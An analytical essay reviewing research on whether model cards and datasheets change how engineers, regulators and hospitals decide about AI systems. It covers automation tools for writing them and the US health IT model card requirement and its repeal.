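In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 11 of the engineers a dataset, a problem to solve and a datasheet, which they were free to ignore. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet, though Boyd had worried that many would ignore it. Three remarked on its length and looked at something else, then came back to it when they had questions about the data.

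Ten out of 11 is probably far higher than the share in an ordinary workplace, because the engineers had only a few files to look at, were earning $40 for the hour, and knew that Boyd was recording their screens.

A company could measure how often employees read its documentation by logging page visits, but the counts would need careful interpretation. Hugging Face, for example, displays the model card on the model's own page, so a visit would count as opening the card even if the visitor only wanted the files. Someone who loads the model from code may never see the page. Visit counts also treat all readers equally, although a compliance officer who blocks a launch after reading a card has more effect than many engineers who glance at it.

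If people look things up in documents instead of reading them through, they may miss warnings placed near the end. For example, an engineer who opens a card to check the required image size may never reach the ethical considerations at the end. Boyd suggests shortening the documents, adding an outline with links, and highlighting the sections everyone should read.

### Readers in government and civil society

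Regulators and campaigners read these documents to protect people from harmful systems, which they usually can't inspect directly. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) report interviews, held between July and October 2023, with 19 people who had experience of informing AI policy. Thirteen worked in civil society and six in law or regulation, and 16 were in the United States. Each picked one of five kinds of document, including Google's model cards and Meta's system cards, and thought aloud while looking through a completed example.

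The participants thought such documents were valuable, but many doubted that the existing ones would help them protect anyone. The documents concentrated on data and accuracy, while participants wanted to know how people would use the system. One researcher was glad that a card addressed some of the known harms of face recognition, but added that "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Another participant found only some of the ranking rules in Meta's card on how Instagram ranks posts. They suspected that Meta had chosen harmless examples, and wanted the full list to work out which rules might hurt which groups.

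Participants also suspected that companies publish documents about their better, lower-risk models and not about the rest. If so, outsiders spend their time on the systems that least need scrutiny. The study didn't check this suspicion against the companies' products. Some participants accepted that companies have no safe way to share documents about unfinished or controversial models, and wanted new arrangements that would let companies ask for criticism early.

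Even a candid document may achieve little if its reader can't act on its contents. One attorney read Microsoft's note on a sentiment analysis feature, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. The attorney thought the limitations were so serious that stating them wasn't enough, and pointed out that the product was on sale anyway. A civil society researcher suggested that people may care less about a harm once they see it written down.

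Participants said that campaigners in some countries rely on public pressure to make companies change. A system card might therefore affect a company's decisions only after somebody turns it into a news story or a complaint. Some participants thought the documents could make things worse by giving a company cover to release a harmful product quickly. Others objected to wording that seemed to pass responsibility to the customer. Microsoft's notes stress the choices system owners make, and one participant wanted to read about Microsoft's own choices instead.

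The participants read real company documents, which makes this study more realistic than most. But it recorded opinions about whether the documents work, and nobody had to make a decision based on one. Some people refused to take part because a technology company had funded the research, so the harshest critics may be missing. The interviews also took place before developers of frontier models began publishing 200-page system cards, which give far more space to risks.

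### What engineers noticed with a datasheet

Boyd's experiment tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. The 23 participants, eight of them students, all worked with machine learning. In July 2020, each spent about 25 minutes planning a system for a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect faces in its shops, then identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour.

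All participants received this description and 171 photographs of faces. Boyd had deliberately made the set unrepresentative, so that about 71% of the photographs appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that Boyd had filled in, partly with invented details. It disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male, and that the people in them might not have consented.

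Participants thought aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
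| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The datasheet probably helped, but the groups are too small to be sure. If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. The effect is more believable because four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. The other three were looking at the photographs or the problem description, as were all four people who raised an issue unprompted without a datasheet.

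Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed issues more often and earlier, meaning during the task rather than in the interview. Boyd couldn't always tell exactly when a participant had noticed something, so the study doesn't compare the times in minutes.

Another possibility, which Boyd raises, is that both groups noticed problems equally often but people with a datasheet were more willing to mention them. Boyd argues that the datasheet would still be useful in that case, because it would show engineers that such concerns are part of the job.

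Even a one-word answer in a datasheet can affect how a reader sees a project. One participant, an engineer, first joked that much of the datasheet was irrelevant, but began to feel uncomfortable about the project after reading that the answer to whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs was "No". One of Heger and colleagues' participants had objected to the same question because answering it would require speculation.

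A datasheet can also reassure people too much. Another participant took its existence as a sign that somebody had already discussed the concerns about the data, but Boyd had written it for the experiment. The participant still read it critically, but a busier engineer might not have.

While they worked, participants proposed too few responses to ethical problems for Boyd to compare people with and without a datasheet. Four people suggested looking for a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet, which may be a sign that it affected their decisions. But one person without a datasheet considered the stronger response of stopping the project altogether.

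Participants who noticed the problem didn't always find a good solution either. One participant without a datasheet looked for a way to darken the skin of people in the existing photographs. Another, who had a datasheet, considered the same idea but dropped it because facial features differ too. Among participants who wanted a more balanced dataset, some wanted it to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from every group, and one wanted it to match the criminal population. A datasheet can show that some groups are scarce in the data, but the engineer still has to decide what to do about it.

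The direct question about ethics was effective. By the end of the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one issue, as had 10 of the 11 with one. Asking takes seconds, while writing a datasheet takes hours, so a company that only wants its engineers to notice fairly obvious problems could start by asking them. Boyd warns that a question on every form might soon get an automatic "no", and suggests asking at irregular intervals. A question also can't supply facts that the engineer doesn't have, such as where the photographs came from.

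A datasheet does not cover every problem. Participants raised bias in the training data most often, but very few questioned the idea of acting on predicted crimes, a problem Boyd had also deliberately included in the task. The datasheet described the photographs but not the shops' plans. Similarly, participants in Kawakami and colleagues' study complained that documentation includes too little about how people will use a system.

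The protests after the killing of George Floyd were in the news at the time, so both groups may have been unusually alert to race and policing. At another time, or with a less notorious technology than face recognition, engineers might notice fewer problems without a datasheet. A datasheet could then make a bigger difference, or engineers might read the same facts without seeing a problem.

### Plainer cards and cards that readers can test

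Crisan and colleagues interviewed 10 specialists, all of whom doubted that an analyst without training in machine learning would understand a model card or know how to act on it. Most objected to the jargon, and all said the amount of text in a standard card made it hard to skim.

The researchers therefore built an interactive card for a sentiment analysis model. It uses less jargon, hides technical details until the reader asks for them, and displays a warning when a group is too small for its score to be reliable. Readers can type in a sentence, see whether the model classifies it as positive or negative, and record any disagreement. They can also upload their own data to test the model. This addresses a basic weakness of written cards, whose writers can't test the model on every reader's data.

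Crisan and colleagues tried this card with 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no degree-level training in it. Half programmed at least weekly, and the other half rarely or never did. Each analyst explored a standard card, then watched a demonstration of the interactive card and explored it. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

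The session favoured the new card because the analysts saw it after they had spent time learning about the same model, and because they got a demonstration that the standard card didn't have. People may also be polite about a prototype when its designers are in the conversation. It is not known whether the 15 would really have used the new card.

The analysts preferred the new card even without its interactive features, because the information was easier to understand. Much of the benefit may therefore come from plainer wording and a better layout, which a writer can provide without building any software. Four analysts felt overloaded by the text, charts and options, so adding features can also make a card harder to use.

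None of the analysts had to choose or recommend a model. The closest anyone came to changing a decision was when one of the specialists, looking at an early design, thought the model worked well for a particular group, then reconsidered after seeing how few examples the score came from. Researchers could test this effect by giving analysts a card with an impressive score from a tiny sample, showing the sample size to only half of them, and counting how many in each half recommend the model.

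### Downloads after researchers added a card

Downloads are closer to a real decision, because people download models for their own purposes and don't know they are part of a study. In *What's documented in AI?*, the researchers added cards to 42 models and used 92 others for comparison. Both groups came from the 5,000 most downloaded models, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had no card or one of at most 100 words before the experiment. The new cards averaged almost 600 words.

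The number of models on Hugging Face was doubling about every five months, so downloads might have changed without the new cards. To allow for this, the researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis:

estimated effect = change in downloads for models with new cards − change for models without them

They measured each change as a percentage of the model's earlier downloads, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result.

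The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. The "moderate" increase that the researchers report therefore comes almost entirely from the second batch.

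The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were looking for models. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November in 2022, within three weeks of both uploads. Chance or a difference between the models in the two batches seems at least as likely. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), gives the experiment less prominence. It puts the design and results in an extended data figure, with further details in the supplement, and no longer mentions them in the abstract. It still describes the effect as moderate. It also declares that two of its authors work for Hugging Face, whereas the earlier version declared no conflict of interest.

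Even a reliable increase in downloads would be hard to interpret. A longer card might help people find the model in a search, or show them how to run it, without anyone reading about its limitations. A good limitations section should also put some people off. Suppose a new card attracts 80 users with its clear instructions and stops 50 others from downloading a model that doesn't suit their data. Downloads go up by 30, and the count doesn't show that 50 people made a better decision because of the card.

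This experiment comes closest to showing an effect on real behaviour, but it provides little evidence on whether documentation makes AI safer or fairer. A specialist with a background in AI research wrote the cards it tested, so the brief or automatically generated cards that many developers publish might have no such effect.

### What filling in a card does for its writer

Many supporters of documentation care as much about the writer's thinking as about the reader's. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues studied this through eight interviews in *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (2024). Each participant played the developer of an imaginary model for assessing either loan applications or university admissions. An earlier paper from the same project, *Using model cards for ethical reflection* (2022), suggests that the developers were selective about the ethical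 issues they addressed.

So a model card doesn't make its writer work through every issue. This may be reasonable if developers spend their limited time on the most serious problems, but they might equally well choose the ones that are easiest to describe or least embarrassing. To find out, researchers could ask loan applicants and independent experts to rank the issues, and check whether the developers had left out any near the top.

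The interviews couldn't show whether a card leads anyone to change a model, because there was no model to change. The participants also had no launch date or customers to consider, whereas a developer at a bank who worried about unfair rejections might have to delay a product and explain why. A conversation about who gets a loan is also likely to raise the subject of discrimination even without a card.

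Heger and colleagues' participants described real datasets from their own work, and some said the questions made them think. But those datasets already existed, so the questions came too late to influence many of the decisions behind them. A fair test would have to start before a team collects any data. Researchers could ask the team for its plans, show it the questions, and then check what it did, for instance whether it recruited more older speakers for a speech dataset. If they recorded only what the team thought, they would miss cases where its managers blocked a change.

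### What a decisive field experiment would measure

Studies of how people react to documentation can't settle whether it improves their decisions. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, call for "effectiveness evaluations", which test, in the setting where people use a tool, whether it causes the results its designers want. For documentation, this would mean an experiment in one or more companies, with real projects and ordinary deadlines.

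The experiment should separate the effect on writers from the effect on readers. To do this, it could randomly assign, for each model, who writes the document and whether the teams that might use the model can see the document straight away.

| | Other teams see the document now | Other teams see it later |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes it | Possible effects on both writer and readers | Possible effect on the writer only |
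| A specialist writes it | Possible effect on readers only | Little or no effect expected |

The separation wouldn't be perfect, because a specialist would have to ask the developer some questions, which might prompt a little reflection, and the specialist and developer might produce documents of different quality. The company also shouldn't hide a serious warning for the sake of research, so an independent reviewer would need to read every document at the start and pass on anything urgent.

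Studies should mainly measure what people do. To study readers, researchers could have independent experts judge in advance which models suit which projects. They would then count how often teams drop an unsuitable model or make it safe to use, perhaps by running an extra test or keeping a person in charge of the final decision. They should also count how often teams reject suitable models, because otherwise a document that led teams to reject every model would appear to work.

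To measure how documentation affects the developers who write it, researchers could count the changes they make before release, such as removing bad data or ruling out a use. Experts would have to judge these changes without knowing which group each developer was in, because a developer who has just filled in a form may make small changes for show.

Page views and reading time would help explain a disappointing result. If hardly anyone opened the documents, the company could move them to where people choose their models. If people read them but made the same choices, the contents may have been unhelpful, or the readers may have lacked the authority to act. The researchers should also record how many hours people spend writing the documents and how many they save in meetings.

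Boyd's results suggest that the comparison should also include teams that get no document, only a colleague who asks what might go wrong. If those teams did as well as the teams with full documentation, the company could avoid a lot of writing.

Harm to the public would be the most important outcome to measure, but serious incidents are rare and may take years to come to light. Decisions are a reasonable substitute, though measuring them still requires a large experiment. If teams fixed 10% of unsuitable choices without documentation and 20% with it, researchers would need about 200 unsuitable choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if many of those choices came from the same few teams. Even a gap as wide as the one Boyd found, 64% against 33%, would take about 40 people in each group to detect reliably,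 more than three times as many as Boyd had.

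## Whether software can reduce the work without emptying the document

A document with uncertain benefits is easier to justify if it takes ten minutes to write than if it takes three hours. Practitioners often ask for software to do some of the work, and Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners expect it to save time and help keep documents up to date. The danger is that software will fill in the form without anyone thinking about the questions.

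### Copying, prompting, skipping and drafting

The simplest tools copy facts that a computer already holds, such as the size of the dataset, the settings of the training run and the software libraries in use. A script can collect these when training finishes and again at every release. Google's Model Card Toolkit, from 2020, works roughly like this, but when Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub in 2022, they found only one repository with a card made this way. They suspect that developers saw little use in a tool that reports numbers but doesn't help with questions about intentions and ethics. Another possible explanation is that few developers on GitHub wanted to write a model card at all.

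Other tools put the questions inside the program where the developer is working, so nobody has to open a separate form. Software can also hide questions that don't apply. On paper, datasheets already let writers skip eight questions about subgroups, privacy and consent if their dataset doesn't relate to people. Software could remove all eight after a single "no". That would save time, but a developer who wrongly assumes that a table of taxi journeys isn't about people would never see the questions.

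A form can also turn short answers into finished text. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) tested this on a smaller task, writing the statement that discloses how academics used AI in a paper. They had 31 authors write statements with and without their form. Statements written with the form were more complete and, on average, 127 characters longer, and authors preferred a version that they could edit. These results may not apply to model cards, which require much more than a disclosure statement.

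The most ambitious tools have a language model draft the whole document from research papers, code and web pages.

### DocML

Bhat and colleagues designed DocML to prompt the writer without writing any of the model card's text. It opens a panel beside the developer's notebook that lists the card's sections. Hovering over a heading shows a short description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples from real cards. Clicking a section creates a text cell in the notebook, so the card and the code stay in the same file. When the developer exports the card, DocML points out any sections still empty.

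DocML also links sections of the card to the code they describe. It identifies stages such as data cleaning and model training from the libraries the code uses, and the developer can correct its mistakes. Someone checking the section on training can then go straight to the relevant code.

The researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had each shared at least one model, and randomly gave the tool to half of them. Everyone received a notebook and a poor model card that did not match the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, then about 20 more to build a new model and update the card.

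| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Added something about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Corrected disagreements between card and notebook, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |
| Kept their own edits consistent in the card and the notebook during the first task | 6 | 2 |

Of the three people who wrote about ethics, one discussed how the model might affect two specific groups, and the other two noted that it used race and ethnicity as inputs. All three were in the DocML group, but this result is weaker than it looks because a technical fault kept one of them from using DocML until the end of the second task. If the tool had no effect, all three would still have been in that group by chance 10% of the time. Excluding the person affected by the fault raises the figure to 20%.

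The improvement in consistency is more convincing because DocML keeps the card's text in the notebook, so there is only one version to edit. But DocML didn't help people find the mistakes already in the card, which both groups mostly missed.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that DocML considerably reduces the effort of checking and managing documentation. They based this on recordings of the sessions and did not measure time saved. Six of the eight people without DocML struggled to find the code that a section described, and one scrolled through the whole notebook several times. Nearly everyone with DocML used its links to find the code. But two people put considerable effort into linking their new code, and two wanted an easier way to do it than several mouse clicks. DocML therefore seems to have changed what people spent their time on, but it is unknown whether it would shorten the job.

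The researchers also acknowledge that a laboratory study is a poor test of reminders. Both groups had just heard about model cards, and the DocML group had watched a tutorial. A developer who sees the same panel every day for a year might stop reading it.

### Cards written by language models

*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents CardGen, a system that answers 31 questions about a model. For each question, a language model picks promising sections of the research paper and the GitHub README, retrieves the relevant passages and writes an answer from them.

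The researchers had people compare eight cards for each of 50 models, one written by Hugging Face staff and seven by different language models. The best language model, Claude 3 Opus, averaged 7.28 for completeness, while the human-written cards averaged 1.92. The human-written cards scored highest on accuracy, but only by 6.66 to 6.56.

We can learn little from these numbers about how often the cards were wrong. On every measure, the eight averages add up to 36, as they would if the cards had been ranked from 1 to 8. The scores therefore seem to show which cards looked more accurate than others, and the eight could have been all good or all bad. A short card also has fewer chances to be wrong, and the generated ones typically ran to more than 4,000 words.

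Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 check whether the retrieved passages supported the answers. Claude 3 Opus scored 85 out of 100 for its summaries of results, but 71 for bias, risks and limitations. GPT-4's own answers scored 86 and 64. These scores don't measure whether the answers were true, since a statement can be true without support from the retrieved passages. Papers also sometimes exaggerate how well a model works, and a card based on such a paper would repeat the exaggeration and still count as supported.

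*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, covering 2,541 models and datasets. Ten language models each wrote cards from the research papers alone. The researchers compared each card with a reference card that also drew on the GitHub repository and the Hugging Face page. The most complete cards filled in 79% of the reference card's fields for models and 70% for datasets. On average, the language models filled in more than 70% of the fields on model details and performance, but less than half of those on ethics and maintenance.

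The reference cards are a weak point because language models drafted and edited them. When the sources contained little about ethics, the drafts tended to use similar placeholder text, so agreement between them is not a sign of accuracy. The model that did best, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, may have had an advantage because it had also selected the passages for the reference cards.

People checked the quality of 100 reference cards, but other language models did most of the judging of the cards in the test. These models gave the top-ranked system an average of 4.5 out of 5 for the accuracy of its model cards. Neither this study nor Liu and colleagues' reports how many false statements a typical generated card contains. To find out, somebody who knows the model would have to check its card line by line.

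The strongest current language models would probably do better than those in either study, since Zhang and colleagues tested mostly small or cheap models. The researchers recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check. Just reading a 4,000-word draft takes about 20 minutes, so a developer may save less time than the software's speed suggests.

### A shorter form

Instead of writing the text automatically, a developer could write less of it. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, propose a format called CRAI-MCF, which divides 217 possible entries into eight modules. They took the entries from existing documentation templates and from 240 popular AI projects, and gave each a weight:

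weight = number of projects that document the entry ÷ 240

The writer starts with the highest-weighted entries and can stop when their total weight reaches a threshold for the module. In the paper's example, the weights of all the entries in a module add up to 2.4, and the threshold is 0.384. Three completed entries, with weights of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05, total 0.26. Two more, with weights of 0.08 and 0.06, bring the total to 0.40, so the module counts as sufficient with about a sixth of the possible weight.

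This gives a busy writer a clear order of work, but the order reflects what developers already document. Yang and colleagues say that the weights don't measure importance, yet recommend following them. An entry on reporting incidents comes near the end of the list because other projects neglect it. Each module has its own threshold, so a team can't entirely skip the one on ethical and social effects, but the formula sets lower thresholds for modules that projects seldom cover.

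In a pilot study, 23 people from industry and academia compared the original documentation of three models with a CRAI-MCF version. They picked the CRAI-MCF version as quicker to understand in 58 of 62 answers, and as the one they would consult in 61 of 63. Everyone saw the cases in the same order, and nobody had to fill in the form or use it in a real project.

The effort estimate also measures the length of the text rather than working time. When Yang and colleagues converted seven existing documents to the new format, keeping all the information, the prose shrank by about 38% on average, not counting tables or code. But somebody had already found the facts in those documents, which is often the slowest part of the job. Writing concisely can also take longer.

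### What the logs leave out

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will miss an appointment, so that staff can send them extra reminders. The table lists the nine sections of the model's card and shows whether software or people would fill in each one.

| Section | What software can supply | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Type, version, date, training settings | Who will answer questions about the model |
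| Intended use | Nothing reliable | Use it for reminders, never for double-booking patients who might not come |
| Factors | The patient groups recorded in the data | Groups that the data doesn't record, such as people without a phone |
| Metrics | The scores and the decision threshold | Why the team chose that threshold |
| Evaluation data | Number of records, dates, missing values | Why the team tested on last winter's appointments |
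| Training data | The same facts, and the spread of groups | Why the team removed three weeks of records |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each recorded group | Whether a difference between groups is acceptable |
| Ethical considerations | A list of harms reported for similar models | Which harms are realistic here, and what the team did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups with too few records to test | What the team tried and abandoned, such as using postcodes |

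The main objection to automation is that it mostly helps with recording what the team did. A log shows that the team removed three weeks of data, but not that they did so because a transport strike had kept patients away. It also leaves out any option the team rejected before running code. And it won't contain a warning against double-booking, because another department might do that later.

These missing entries are often the ones a reader most needs, and Winecoff and Bogen add that knowing the reasons for a decision helps people challenge it. If a clinic double-booked the patients the model flagged, people who struggle to get to hospital could also wait longer when they arrive, and a reader could not learn about that risk from the number of training records.

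Developers also tend to write down the facts without help, so a tool that fills in the training section can make a card longer without adding what most cards lack, such as a description of the model's limitations.

Software can sometimes recover the reason for a choice, for example if the team discussed it in a code review or with a coding assistant. Otherwise a language model has to guess. It might write that the team chose the threshold "to balance missed appointments against unnecessary reminders", which sounds like a reason but would fit almost any threshold.

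Automation can also keep writers from thinking through their data, which is why Gebru and colleagues wanted people to fill in datasheets by hand. Someone at the hospital who has to explain the postcodes might realise that another column reveals much the same thing about patients' incomes. That person may never read the question if a tool has already answered it.

The objection is strong for entries on reasons and misuse, but weaker for facts. Error rates for each patient group are among the most useful entries on the card and among the most tedious to update by hand. Once the team has chosen the groups, a script can repeat the test at every release. Automation would also help where there is no documentation at all. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found no README for 753,881 of the 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face in December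 2025. Even a card with only the model's type, licence and training data would be an improvement for many of the models without one.

### Whether the saved time goes to the hard questions

Developers who no longer have to copy numbers may use the time to think about misuse, as supporters of automation can argue, but none of these studies shows that they do. The DocML experiment comes closest, since people spent less effort looking for code and some wrote about ethics. But DocML also showed them descriptions of the ethics sections, which alone may have made the difference. The experiment also gave everyone a fixed time to work on documentation, whereas an engineer who saves an hour at work may well spend it on the product.

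A company could test whether developers use the time saved by automation to improve the document. It could give two groups the same questions and prompts, but fill in the facts automatically for only one. The group with the automated facts might write better answers about reasons and misuse, or it might only finish sooner, in which case automation would have saved work without improving the document.

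Software might help with the hard questions more directly by suggesting answers. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafts the risk section of a model card. The tool searches 2,672 different risk sections from Hugging Face and 649 real incidents, then lists possible harms for each use of the model and ways to reduce them. This could help developers who find it hard to imagine what might go wrong, although the tool may miss harms that nobody has reported.

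In the final study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two AI models for tasks in the media industry. With RiskRAG's reports, they explained their choices better and decided more cautiously than with ordinary model cards. This is encouraging evidence about readers, but it doesn't show whether developers who receive such a draft think harder about their own model or publish the draft without reading it.

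Filling in forms by hand doesn't guarantee reflection either. Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 Hugging Face cards in July 2024 and found that only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had the same risk text as another card. Winecoff and Bogen warn that busy practitioners may get around a manual process with "unaccountable automation" of their own. An employer who bans drafting tools may therefore get copied text or unlabelled chatbot answers.

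It would be safer for software to fill in the facts and rerun the tests, while a named person writes the entries on reasons and misuse. That person could write a first answer before seeing the software's suggestions, so that the suggestions add to their thinking instead of replacing it. For the hospital's model, this might mean three or four short paragraphs, which the software should leave blank until somebody writes them.

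## Whether requirements produce useful documents or only completed forms

An employer can refuse to launch a product without those paragraphs, and a government can refuse to certify it. Such a rule addresses the incentive problem, because the writer no longer has to weigh three hours of work against benefits that mostly go to other people. But the writer may then do only as much as the rule's enforcer checks.

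### Rules inside companies and at conferences

Chang and Custis's interviewees described four ways their organisations made documentation hard to skip. Some required it for the review before a product launch, and some required the team to hand it over before the project counted as finished. Others put it in the work plan as a task (a "ticket") or ran their meetings around written documents.

A launch review has the most force, since a team that wants to ship can't ignore it. But it comes after the team has made most of its decisions about data and design, when the writer has the least time to spare. With a ticket, the request can come much earlier, and the writer gets working hours for the job, which managers often forget to provide. One of the teams also added information from its completed tickets to the documentation to avoid losing important details.

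Reviews depend on both sides understanding the form the same way, but Chang and Custis found that product teams and review teams at large technology companies sometimes used the same terms differently. If an engineer wrote "tested for bias" after looking through a few outputs, and the reviewer took it to mean a comparison of error rates between groups, the product would pass even though neither of them had been dishonest.

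The best example in the study comes from a consultant whose team had business analysts to write the requirements, developers to build from them and testers to check the result. The analysts had to write well because "the next person will not get it otherwise". A poor document soon caused trouble for a colleague, who knew whom to complain to. The limitations section of a model card rarely has a reader like that, because another developer can build on the model without needing to know which people it works badly for.

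These accounts probably came disproportionately from companies where such rules had gone well. Chang and Custis didn't compare documents from before and after a rule, and they left testing their recommendations to future work.

Academic conferences have an advantage over most employers, because reviewers can compare the checklist with the paper. If authors tick a box saying they report how much their results vary between runs, the reviewer can look for the figures. NeurIPS makes its checklist compulsory but tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject the paper. This should reduce the temptation to bluff, but it also lets authors admit to an omission without fixing it. A company could copy this approach by accepting "we did not test this" on the form and then deciding whether to launch anyway.

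### Model cards for American health software

The United States has required model cards for some health software since the start of 2025, but the requirement is about to end. It is part of a certification programme for electronic health records run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency. Certification is legally voluntary, but developers can hardly sell to hospitals without it. Nearly all acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, as do about three-quarters of office-based doctors, according to a letter that the California Department of Justice (2026) sent to the agency.

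The agency finalised the requirement in January 2024 as part of a rule called HTI-1. It applies to predictive tools in certified software, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a score for how likely a patient is to return to hospital. For each tool, the developer has to provide 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, lists the main ones:

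- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule gave developers until 31 December 2024 to comply. It required them to give users access to a plain-language description from within the software and to manage the tools' risks.

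HTI-1 did less about missing answers. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that the agency had proposed that software clearly indicate when the attributes of another company's tool were unavailable, but dropped this from the final rule. A hospital could therefore find the same unexplained blanks that make Hugging Face cards hard to interpret.

The agency proposed removing the model cards in December 2025, when they had been in use for less than a year. It confirmed the decision in October 2026, and the requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

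### Whether anybody opened the cards

The agency's main argument was that nobody seemed to use the cards. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2025), it stated that there was no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one source attribute. It had also found no public evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. The agency concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing a tool.

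This is weak evidence, because a hospital that reads a card and decides against a tool has little reason to announce it, and a year is a short time for researchers to study the question and publish the results. The software developers were best placed to count how often people opened the cards, but they wanted the requirement removed. The claim that most clinicians lack the time or background to use the cards also came from developers. Their trade group, the EHR Association, made it in an April 2025 letter, less than four months after the requirement began. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations.

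Developers can count how much people use a software function when they have to. For another function in the same software, which lets clinicians reconcile lists of a patient's medications, the proposal cites figures from three large developers. Customers of one had reconciled 66 million medications. The agency gave no such count for source attributes, so people may not have read the cards, or may have read them without anyone keeping track.

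Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of comments on the label opposed removing it, and that some named a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams as the real readers. It is plausible that clinicians ignored the cards, since a doctor who gets a sepsis alert on a night shift won't stop to read about the training data, but many commenters thought this was beside the point.

If they are right, even a successful card would normally be opened only a few times, since a committee might open it once and turn the tool down. To find out, the agency would have needed to ask purchasing committees what they read and whether it changed a decision. The comments are also inconclusive, because people who oppose a change are more likely to write in, and a committee that could use a card may not use it.

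### What hospitals did with the information

California's letter is better evidence that hospitals needed the information than that they used it. In August 2022, the state's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and reported that important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but reported no internal check on whether doing so affected bias. The inquiry began more than two years before model cards became compulsory, so it shows the problem the cards were supposed to solve but offers little evidence of whether they solved it.

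The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others that has developed its own model card. In March 2025, its members rated transparency about AI as important in about 90% of more than 150 responses. This measures perceived usefulness among people who had joined an organisation devoted to the subject. The coalition had also deployed its cards in 36 health systems, which is stronger evidence of demand because taking part requires some effort from a hospital. Neither figure measures whether the cards changed anyone's decisions.

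One source, *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* in an online guide, says that the requirement led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card format in their own AI governance. Hospitals that build predictive tools for use in certified software are in much the same position as commercial developers, so they had to provide the 31 attributes themselves. The guide's checklist for new clinical AI tools also includes them. If the account is accurate, the rule prompted some hospitals to request information they might not otherwise have requested, but this is not evidence that they turned down a bad tool.

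An older case in the letter shows the kind of problem a card could have helped people notice. A 2019 study in *Science* examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

HTI-1 requires developers to describe a tool's output. If the developer had written "predicts the patient's future healthcare costs," an alert reader would have had a fair chance of spotting the problem. The developer could also have filled in the same box with "predicts the patient's level of risk," which would have hidden it. The agency could require an answer, but only a knowledgeable reader would have seen that the second one wasn't good enough.

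### Why the repeal doesn't settle the argument

Some of the agency's reasons for removing the cards had little to do with whether the cards worked. HTI-1 had cited presidential orders on AI and racial equity that the next administration revoked, and the proposal presented the removal as a way to comply with a new order on American leadership in AI. Developers also complained that HTI-1 applied to them and not to other technology companies selling similar tools. Covering those companies too would fix this unfairness, but ONC conceded that it didn't have the power to do so. California replied that the agency shouldn't set its standards by the least regulated company in the market.

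The figures on costs and benefits are not much help. When the agency adopted HTI-1, it estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now says it understands that the benefits are not being realised. The estimate was a forecast and the later judgement rests on a lack of published research, so neither is based on measurements of what happened in hospitals. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the official saving from the new rule, but that figure covers the whole package, including the removal of 14 certification criteria, not just the model cards.

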